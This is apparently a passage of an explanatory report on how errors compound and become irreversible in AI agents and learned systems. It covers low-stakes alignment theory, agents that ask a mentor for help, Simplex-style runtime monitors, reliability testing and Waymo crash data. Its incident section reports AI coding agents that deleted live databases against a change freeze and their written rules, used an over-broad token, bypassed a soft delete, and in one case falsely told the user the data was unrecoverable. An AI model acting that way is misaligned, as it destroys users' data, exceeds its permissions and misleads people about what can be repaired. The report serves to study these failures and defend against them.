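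An agent that writes software is in a better position because it can usually wait for a check, and it can run its code on a copy of the data that can be discarded if something goes wrong. But tests miss some errors, and if the same model wrote the code and the tests, both may rest on the same misunderstanding of what the user wanted. The agent also eventually has to run some commands on a real system, and any check on those has to happen before they run.

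## What if a single mistake cannot be undone?

Voting, checking and self-correction all rely on correcting an error at a later step, which is impossible if the error is irreversible. If an agent errs on 1% of its steps and can't undo 1% of those errors, it has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps without permanent damage and about a 37% chance of completing 10,000, however well it recovers from its other errors.

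For a 99% chance of avoiding permanent damage over 10,000 steps, the risk per step must fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million. The developer could look for a model that errs a hundred times less often. Alternatively, the model could still err on 1% of its steps if only one error in 10,000 were irreversible. This may not require a better model, because whether an error can be undone often depends on the model's surroundings. Deleting a database, for example, is a disaster unless there is a fresh backup on another machine. The recoverability measure u would be small with that backup and enormous without it.

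Irreversible steps are rarely spread evenly across a task. Suppose a job of 10,000 steps includes only 20 commands that could cause permanent damage, and each has a 1% chance of doing so. The chance of permanent damage is then about 18%, and it would be the same if the job had 100,000 steps but still only those 20 commands. A check that stopped 95% of the destructive commands would reduce it to about 1%. A person might also be able to review the 20 commands carefully, which would be impractical for all 10,000 steps.

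| | Errors are repairable | One error can be final |
|---|---|---|
| Short task | Answering a question in a chat, where the user can ask again | Running one command that deletes a database and its only backup |
| Long task | Writing a program on a copy that the user can throw away | Operating on a patient |

As with the program that reads a single scan, the danger in the short task on the right has nothing to do with compounding.

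### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out an AI agent on Replit, a platform for building software. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on all changes. SFist's *Local company's AI agent panics, deletes production data* (2025) reports that Lemkin had also told the agent to show him every proposed change first.

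The agent then told Lemkin that nothing could bring the data back. But The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes. The software blogger Jack Vanlightly writes that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice, ran the rollback and recovered his data. A single destructive action was enough to lose the database. The agent's false claim was closer to compounding, because a user who believed it would have made a temporary loss permanent.

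In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* and Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* both relay an account published by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment (a separate copy for testing) when its credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It used an access token that was meant for a narrow purpose but gave broad powers at Railway, the company's cloud provider. A single call to Railway deleted the volume without any request for confirmation. The volume held both the live data and the backups.

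This took nine seconds. The newest surviving backup was three months old, and PocketOS had to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Several misjudgements came before the call that destroyed the data. They didn't need a long task to build up, and the last of them would have caused the loss even if every earlier step had been flawless. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. That may be accurate, but a model's later explanation isn't a record of what caused its behaviour.

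A similar report came from Russia in July 2026, titled *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("'The database is destroyed. I am to blame'"; Antipov, 2026). It describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

We can't tell from these cases how often agents destroy data, because nobody has counted the commands that did no harm. The cases may also overrepresent sudden failures, since a database deleted in seconds is more likely to make the news than a project that slowly fills up with small errors.

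### When can a system learn from its errors in use?

Developers often improve a system by collecting the errors it makes in use and training on them. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks when this is good enough. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care instead about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain.

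In a low-stakes situation, distribution shift, which sent the drifting car off the road, is a temporary problem. The system may do badly for a while after its inputs change, but retraining will eventually adapt it. Its mistakes in the meantime do little harm because no decision matters much.

Christiano also states this as a formula. The goal is to keep the system's total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, to within roughly

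ρ × k × √T

Here T is the number of decisions and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before an error can influence training. ρ is the largest loss that one decision can add if every later decision is good, so it is closely related to u. The argument resembles the one behind DAgger's guarantee, since the total loss is the sum of the losses each decision adds when good decisions follow it.

Suppose a delivery firm's routing system can lose at most £10 on any one decision, and the developers can train on each result within 100 decisions. Ignoring constants, the loss over a million decisions is at most £1 million, or £1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions it is at most £10 million, or 10 pence per decision, so early errors matter less the longer the system runs.

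Suppose one decision could cost £1 billion. The limit for 100 million decisions then rises to a million billion pounds, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. The system may still perform very well on average while making one ruinous decision in 100 million. But retraining can only happen after the loss, and no number of good deliveries makes up for it.

Even in low-stakes situations, the guarantee is partly a conjecture. The √T limit has been proved for a simple class of training problems (convex ones) that excludes neural networks, and Christiano gives only informal reasons to expect something similar for them. He also doesn't think low-stakes situations are necessarily harmless. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, he writes, many small errors could gradually make things worse. Each error would be repairable, but the damage could become permanent because nobody noticed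 the errors.

### Asking before acting

If a mistake can't be undone, a system needs a way to learn to avoid it without making it first. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent can take one of two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with nothing to show which is which. Trial and error can't guarantee a good result, because the first try may leave the agent with low reward permanently. The problem becomes easy if the agent can ask a mentor who knows which action is the good one.

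Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, had already studied how often an agent needs such a mentor. At each step the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who then shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes, and the product of these chances is the chance of getting through the whole run. The aim is to come as close as possible to the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe, while asking on a smaller share of steps as runs get longer.

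Their first result is that an agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a long enough run if it asks the mentor for help on a share of its steps that shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer. This holds even if the mentor is perfectly safe and similar situations carry similar risks. Suppose that situations fall into 100,000 equally common groups, and that knowing the right action in one group reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks 10,000 questions in a million steps learns about at most a tenth of the groups and has to guess in the rest, and half its guesses are wrong. In one version of their construction, a wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 400,000, but about 450,000 wrong guesses leave the agent with a 32% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

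The positive result needs two main assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes aren't final. And what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one, which they call *local generalization*. The agent then follows two rules:

1. It keeps scores for the possible policies according to how often they agree with the mentor, asks occasional questions at random to update the scores, and usually follows a policy with a good score.
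2. Before it acts, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds none that is close enough, it asks.

The first rule limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the second limits how dangerous each can be. The agent requires a closer match for longer runs, so the total extra risk, not only the risk per step, shrinks towards zero as the planned run gets longer.

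The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also do something useful. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. This rules out a flattering comparison that some earlier theories allow, in which an agent that has already landed in Hell counts as successful if it makes the best of it there. Nobody ever resets the agent, and it may never meet exactly the same situation twice. With similar assumptions, its average shortfall per step tends to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. Over T steps, the number of questions grows roughly as

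T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The table shows what this means as a share of steps, ignoring constants.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation (n) | Share of steps with a question, 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

In the 2024 paper the exponent is (4n+1)/(4n+2), so the agent asks even more often. The shrunken picture used to steer the racing kart had 475 pixels. Unless such pictures were condensed into a few numbers, the agent would need help almost constantly for any realistic length of time. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that when n is large, the number of questions grows only slightly more slowly than T, and that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

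Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use a different rule for when to ask. Their imitator considers many models of how the demonstrator behaves and uses only the best-supported ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models gives it, and asks with the remaining probability. Suppose three models put the chance that a driver turns left at 70%, 60% and 50%, and otherwise the driver turns right. The imitator turns left with probability 50%, turns right with probability 30%, and asks with probability 20%. If any of those models gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action unaided.

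The chance that the imitator asks the demonstrator for help provably falls towards zero, although it may never stop asking entirely. An event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge also stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. Both results hold without resets. The first holds in any kind of environment, and the second holds in any environment that responds to an action the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator takes it. The main assumption is that one of the imitator's models matches the demonstrator exactly. The imitator must also keep quite improbable models under consideration, or it might discard the right one.

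In a toy test, the demonstrator was a travel agent who recommended restaurants to three fussy clients. A client left for good once it became clear that the recommendations didn't match their taste. The imitator had about half a million models to choose from. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the agent an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation on only three steps in eight, so the imitator asked on about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

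This is far better than the theorem guarantees. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem shows only that the cubes of the imitator's chances of asking add up to less than about 2 × 10^50. Any run of 32,768 steps meets that bound, even if the imitator asks every time. The test also favored the imitator because one of its models was exactly right, which Cohen and colleagues accept is often unrealistic with a real demonstrator.

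### What the helper has to do

These guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can supply a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

The theories also assume that the helper always answers immediately. A software agent can usually wait until morning for an answer, but the drifting car can't wait at all. Some systems, such as a spacecraft out of radio contact, have nobody to ask.

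A person who approves an agent's commands may miss harmful ones when they are rare. Suppose an agent asks a person to approve 100 commands a day, and one in 1,000 would do serious harm. The person then sees a harmful command about once every ten working days, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones, and may be paying less attention by then. As the agent improves, harmful commands become rarer and the person gets less practice at catching them.

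The agent also has to recognise when it needs help. The algorithm in the 2025 paper relies on a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to detecting unfamiliar inputs, which remains a major open problem. The PocketOS deletion shows why it is hard. A command that deletes a test volume may look almost the same to a language model as one that deletes the live data. An agent that judged similarity by appearance could have found many harmless precedents and gone ahead without asking for help. Somebody would have to provide a better description of the situation, one that clearly distinguishes the two commands.

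### Making fewer steps final

Engineers can reduce the burden on the helper by making more actions reversible. A delete command can be a "soft delete" that moves data to a bin that empties after 30 days, and a payment can wait ten minutes before it leaves the account. Backups can sit where the agent's credentials don't work. But a reversible default gives little protection if the agent can choose the irreversible version. According to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent at PocketOS bypassed a soft delete and erased the data immediately.

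Developers can limit the damage from a single error by expanding an agent's permissions in stages. A new agent might at first only read data, then change test data, and later change a few live records an hour. These limits reduce ρ in Christiano's formula, so developers can learn from errors at each stage without ruinous losses. A token that worked only in the staging environment would have kept the PocketOS mistake from reaching the live data. But a good record at one stage is weak evidence about errors that become possible only at the next, where the agent has new powers and meets new situations.

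Confirmation requires a person to approve the irreversible steps that remain. It is dependable only if something other than the model enforces it. Lemkin's instruction to show every change was text in the agent's input, and a model can fail to follow an instruction. The PocketOS agent had a written rule against running destructive commands that nobody had requested, but the rule didn't prevent the deletion. As Techzine notes, rules in prompts don't work as enforceable controls. If Railway had refused to delete a volume until a person typed its name, the agent's failure to follow its rules would have mattered much less.

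The wording of the request also matters. If the agent had asked Crane whether it could delete an unused staging volume, he might well have agreed, because the question would have contained the agent's mistake. A useful request would use the provider's records to show that the volume holds live data and the only recent backups.

### A simple controller in reserve

A person can't confirm 30 steering commands a second. For machines that act this quickly, engineers can add a second, much simpler controller that takes over near danger. Crenshaw (2008) describes the idea's best-known statement, a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". The design is known as the Simplex architecture, and it works like this:

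1. The complex controller, which today may be a neural network, proposes an action.
2. A monitor works out whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety after that action.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over.
4. The complex controller gets control back once the machine has recovered.

Sha explains the principle with a program that sorts lists. The program uses a new and possibly faulty sorting method, then checks the result. If the result is wrong, the program falls back on bubble sort, which is slow but simple enough to verify. The sorted list is then always correct, whatever the new method does. Sha adds that this would hold even if a human did the sorting.

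The monitor on a moving machine has to act before the damage happens. A driverless truck, for example, might be heading for the edge of a quay at 10 metres a second. Its simple controller can only brake, and at 5 metres per second squared the truck needs 10 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the truck may travel another metre before the brakes come on. The monitor must therefore hand control to the simple controller at least 11 metres from the edge.

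The neural network's error rate doesn't appear in this calculation. The network could be wrong once or on every step, and the truck would still stop, so its errors can compound only as far as the boundary. They still reduce performance, because a truck that keeps braking delivers nothing, but they don't wreck the truck. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also notes that the simple controller needn't be able to do everything the learned one does.

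*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes how to apply the design to two systems with deep-learning components. *GURU* (2026) cites work that applies it to flight control and spacecraft, and proposes a version for teams of AI agents. Learned agents do the main work, a validated program such as a collision-avoidance algorithm serves as a backup, and explicit rules determine which one is in control.

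### Somebody has to draw the boundary

The truck is safe only if its engineers know in advance how quickly it can stop. On ice it might brake at 1 metre per second squared and need 50 metres to stop. A monitor designed for dry ground would still hand over to the simple controller at 11 metres, and the truck would go over the edge at nearly 9 metres a second. Engineers could assume ice all year round, but then the simple controller would keep interrupting needlessly on dry days.

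*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a safe switching rule can only be as good as engineers' description of the region from which the simple controller can recover. Engineers must also design a new rule for each system. This may be manageable in a warehouse or a port. But for an agent with access to a company's computers, the region's boundary depends on details such as where the backups are, which may change without anyone updating the monitor.

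The monitor and the simple controller can also fail. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) says engineers should show that the monitor detects hazards early enough, and should examine the sensors, power supplies and processors that the controllers share. A dirty lens on a shared camera might lead the neural network towards the edge of the quay and also hide the edge from the monitor.

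A boundary also covers only the dangers that somebody thought to include. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that monitors for self-driving vehicles focus on local hazards, such as collisions or leaving the road, rather than on whether the vehicle can still finish its mission. An electric truck could avoid every obstacle and still take so many wrong turns that it ran out of power in the desert. No single step would cross the boundary, so the monitor would not intervene as the errors compounded.

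Some tasks have no simple safe action to fall back on. A truck can brake, and an agent that edits files can usually stop and wait, but if a surgical robot stops halfway through closing an artery, the patient bleeds. A fallback would have to finish the repair, so it would need much of the skill of the system it replaced.

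## Can a learned system be shown to be reliable before its first real use?

Where no simple controller can take over, people have to rely on the learned system itself. In high-stakes use, they need to know that it is reliable before the first patient or passenger depends on it. Testing is the obvious way to find out, and it is easy to calculate how much testing is needed to support a given claim of reliability.

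### How many tests does a claim need?

Suppose a system fails on a share p of its tasks. Its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is below 5%, a tester who sees n clean results can reject p with 95% confidence. The highest failure rate that the tester can't reject is about

3/n

because e^(−3) is about 5%. So 300 clean tests show that the failure rate is below about 1%, and a claim of at most one failure in a million takes about three million clean tests. If the system fails once along the way, the 3 becomes 4.7, and the same claim takes 4.7 million tests.

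The tests must also resemble real use, and the system must stay the same throughout. A developer who retrains the system after a failure can't simply add the old test results to the new ones, because the retrained system may fail on cases the old one handled correctly.

The same difficulty applies to software that involves no learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that ordinary statistical methods would require impractical amounts of testing for any software on which lives depend. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this would take three billion hours without such an error, and 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need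 about 340 years to complete them.

Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how quickly bugs become rarer during testing, but they found this still takes too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, as in von Neumann's voting scheme. This relies on the versions failing independently, which is very hard to establish when failures are so rare.

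Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, distinguished building a very reliable program from demonstrating that it is reliable, and thought the demonstration was more often the obstacle. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

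For driverless cars, the best-known calculation comes from Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for RAND, a research institute. The US then had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018) quotes the report's conclusion that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so showing the same for injuries would take only about 4 million miles without one.

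Compounding doesn't change the number of tests needed to show that a system is reliable. A program that reads one scan and returns one diagnosis needs as many failure-free diagnoses as a driving system needs failure-free drives to support the same claim about its failure rate. But drives take longer, and three million ten-minute drives would take one car 57 years without a break, so a developer might prefer to test single steps of the drive.

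### Can short tests stand in for long ones?

Suppose a developer wants to show that a system completes 99% of its 1,000-step tasks. Testing whole tasks takes 300 runs without a failure, or 300,000 steps. Testing single steps instead means showing that the error rate per step is below 1 in 100,000, which also takes 300,000 steps without an error. Single-step tests can still take much less time, because the developer can score steps from existing recordings or run them all at once.

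The developer estimates the success rate for a whole task by multiplying the success rates of its steps. This is valid only if errors are independent and the test situations match those the system's own actions will produce in use.

Take an invented accounting agent that enters invoices into a ledger in batches of 200. Its developer tests it on 1,000 batches of only 20 invoices, and 980 of them come out faultless. That corresponds to an error rate of about 0.1% per invoice, so the developer expects 0.999^200, or 82%, of full batches to be faultless. But suppose that after 20 invoices the agent's own notes have become long and cluttered, and its error rate rises to 1%. The true figure is then

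0.999^20 × 0.99^180 = 16%

Testing twenty full batches would very probably reveal the problem, because the developer would expect about 16 to be faultless and get about three. Testing another million batches of 20 would not reveal it. A small test at full length can therefore be more useful than a huge test of short pieces, at least for finding out whether the extrapolation is badly wrong.

Multiplying success rates can also make a system look much less reliable than it is if its errors cluster, as they often do when AI agents repeat the same task.

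### The same task twenty times

A company that lets an agent issue refunds wants it to get the same kind of refund right every time. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents in simulated customer service, introduced a score for this called *pass^k*. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If the agent succeeded in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

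C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With four successes in five attempts and k = 2, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate is 60%. An older score, *pass@k*, requires only one success in k attempts, which in this case gives 100%. That score is appropriate when a reliable check can pick out the good attempt. When every attempt has real consequences, pass^k is the better guide.

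Two benchmarks show how misleading it can be to multiply success rates. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) had agents attempt each of 507 business tasks 20 times. *E-Bench* (2026) used three attempts at tasks that require an agent to make exact changes to a product's data. The fourth column below shows what the average success rate would imply if every attempt were independent and every task equally hard.

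| Model and benchmark | Attempts per task | Average success | All succeed, by multiplication | All succeed, from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, business tasks | 20 | 58.3% | 0.002% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.2, business tasks | 20 | 46.3% | 0.00002% | 11.8% |
| Kimi K3, E-Bench | 3 | 73.8% | 40% | 58.8% |

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, fails many tasks, but mostly the same ones each time. It ranked fifth on average success but second on pass^20 (success on all 20 attempts), just behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.5%. Kimi K3 was far less consistent. It solved 93.9% of the business tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%.

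The business benchmark's figures for 20 attempts are slightly generous. They come from raising each task's success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts still counts for 36%. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 attempts on 44 tasks, or 8.7% of the total. Even 20 successes out of 20 show only that a task's failure rate is below about 14%.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents three times each on multi-stage analytical tasks. On tasks where the right decision was to divert the work, rather than go ahead or stop, 11 agents never got all three attempts right, and the best did so on 11% of tasks. Retrying would rarely fix these repeated failures, but a developer could discover the weakness quickly and give such decisions to a person.

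Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in GAIA and in a corrected part of τ-bench. They scored the agents on consistency, on how well they handled changed conditions, and on how well their stated confidence predicted success. They concluded that two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

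That conclusion depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues define reliability. For a task with success rate p, their score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. If a model improves from no successes to four in five, its score falls from 1 to 0.36, although most users would prefer the improved model. They deliberately separate reliability from accuracy because a user can plan around a predictable failure. But small gains in their score don't mean that agents fail nearly as often as they did in 2024.

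Rabanser and colleagues also found that the agents usually coped with faults injected into their tools, but many did worse when the same instruction was worded differently. A test with one wording may therefore overstate how well they would do with real customers. The newest models broke rules less often, and severe violations were rare. The researchers leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

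Agents on these benchmarks fail far more often than aviation allows. Self-driving cars provide the best evidence about a learned system with a long record in dangerous work.

### 271 million miles without a driver

Waymo runs a taxi service with no human driver in the car, using software that includes trained neural networks. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in five US metropolitan areas. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with an estimate for human drivers on similar streets in the same areas.

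Waymo's early results show how little a clean record can prove. *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues) reported no injuries in the first million driverless miles. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) later covered 7.14 million miles. The third column of the table gives the highest injury-crash rate compatible with each record at 95% confidence, assuming crashes are independent. The first row uses the human figure from the second.

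| Driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Highest rate not ruled out | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 | 3.0 | 2.80 |
| 7.14 million | 0.41 | 1.1 | 2.80 |
| 271.3 million | 0.67 | 0.76 | 3.77 |

A perfect first million miles could not show that the cars were safer than people. After seven million the difference was clear, even though the cars had been in about three injury crashes. (The human figure rose later partly because Waymo moved into other areas and changed its method.)

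In the June 2026 data, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag went off, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. It had about three crashes in the last category, where the benchmark predicts 58. With so few crashes, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99% when accounting for chance alone. Waymo says it still has too few miles to judge deaths separately, although its total has nearly reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

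The most recent peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The largest improvement over the human benchmarks was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Injury crashes of this kind were 96% less frequent (95% interval 87% to 99%), and those that set off airbags were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%).

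Waymo employees wrote much of this research, so independent checks are valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that insurers fund, published one in July 2026. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Phoenix had the largest reduction, at 76%, followed by Los Angeles at 71%, while in San Francisco the driverless rate was only 35% below the human one. In Austin, it was 4% higher than the human rate, but Collision Repair Mag notes that the researchers had only about 555,000 miles there. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives a human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles for the whole study, which would mean about two crashes over that distance. By June 2026, Waymo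 had 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes there.

### Do the cars drift?

The drifting car from the start of the report would eventually leave the road and have a single-vehicle crash. Waymo's cars had two such crashes that caused injuries, compared with 72 in the human benchmark. None set off an airbag, compared with 54 expected from the benchmark. IIHS also found 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile.

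*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types in federal reports of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with the mix in police-recorded human crashes. The comparison doesn't require mileage, so it could include cars from several companies, though most of the driverless crashes involved Waymo. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of the driverless crashes, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share, depending on which crashes were counted. A language model sorted the reports, but its known errors tended to overcount single-vehicle crashes, so they can't explain the result. The method can't show how often the cars crash.

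When Waymo's cars are hit, it is often from behind. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS report, found that they rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

This is strong evidence that a system with learned components can make very long runs of decisions without its errors building up to a crash. If the software made ten decisions a second and the cars averaged 25 miles an hour, one injury crash every 1.5 million miles would mean about two billion decisions between crashes. Those decisions are very unlikely to have all been exactly right. The cars probably make small errors all the time and either correct them or have enough room on the road for them not to matter.

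### What the crash record leaves open

Some of the safety benefit may come from empty cars. Jang found that 52% of the driverless crashes happened with no passenger on board. An injury occurred in 66% of human crashes and 28% of driverless ones, but in 44% of the driverless crashes with a passenger. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap in injury rates between human and driverless crashes. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. It adds that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as injury crashes, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. The reply is persuasive for the overall claim, but the injury figures still include the effect of empty cars.

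The benchmark also covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo explains that it can't make the same comparison with only sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. The 82% reduction in risk therefore may not apply to a careful driver who takes a Waymo instead of driving.

Another limit, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), is that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo's and IIHS's comparisons both leave out freeways. The record therefore supports claims about the streets where the cars have driven, but provides much weaker evidence of how they would perform in snow, on unmapped roads or at high speeds.

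The record also pools miles from all of Waymo's software and hardware versions. Waymo argues that smaller samples would make the comparison less precise. Pooling is a sensible way to measure the service's effect on safety, but the newest version has driven far fewer than 271 million miles, and a strict use of the 3/n rule would restart the mile count with each version.

The cars can also ask a person for help understanding an unusual situation. Waymo calls this remote assistance and says it is part of how the company expanded safely. The crash figures therefore include the effect of this help, and can't show how safe the cars would be without it.

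The most important limit on what Waymo's example shows about first use is that the company introduces its service gradually. In posts from July and August 2026, Waymo described testing a new vehicle model with a specialist on board, and starting driverless trips in four new cities with its own employees as riders. In Dallas, it planned to test driverless cars on freeways before offering public rides there. By the time a member of the public rides alone, the software has already encountered many of the local situations while a specialist could still step in, or while the company was limiting who was exposed to the risk. Few surgical operations can be introduced this gradually, and the method won't work for an action that has to succeed the first time anyone tries it.

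### Evidence that regulators accept

Waymo relies on a *safety case*, not the crash record, to decide whether a new version is ready. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Simulation can supply some of that evidence before a car reaches the road. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurately the simulation represents the cars and the people around them.

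Aviation authorities have faced the same problem with ordinary software for decades. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements made during development. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, does recommend statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

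DO-178C mainly requires evidence of how developers specified, wrote and checked the program. They must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. For the most critical software, developers must also use tests to show that each condition in the program's decisions has its intended effect. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the FAA also requires flight-critical software to run deterministically.

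These rules apply to software in general, and a learned component fits some of them better than others. A network whose settings no longer change can be deterministic, giving the same command whenever it receives the same image. Tracing a requirement to the part of the network that meets it is much harder. An engineer can point to the line of a conventional program that limits the rudder's angle, but not to the numbers in a network that make it steer back to the middle of the lane. The engineer could trace the steering requirement to training data and test results instead, but would then have to ask again how many tests are enough.

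Putting a monitor and a simple controller around the network reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose the network fails dangerously at most once in 10,000 flight hours, and the monitor misses at most one such failure in 100,000. Together they would meet the target of one catastrophe per billion hours. Demonstrating the first rate takes about 30,000 flight hours without a dangerous failure, and demonstrating the second takes about 300,000 staged failures, all caught by the monitor. Both are feasible, whereas three billion failure-free hours are not. The calculation holds only if the staged failures resemble those that will happen in flight, which are hard to list in advance for a learned system.
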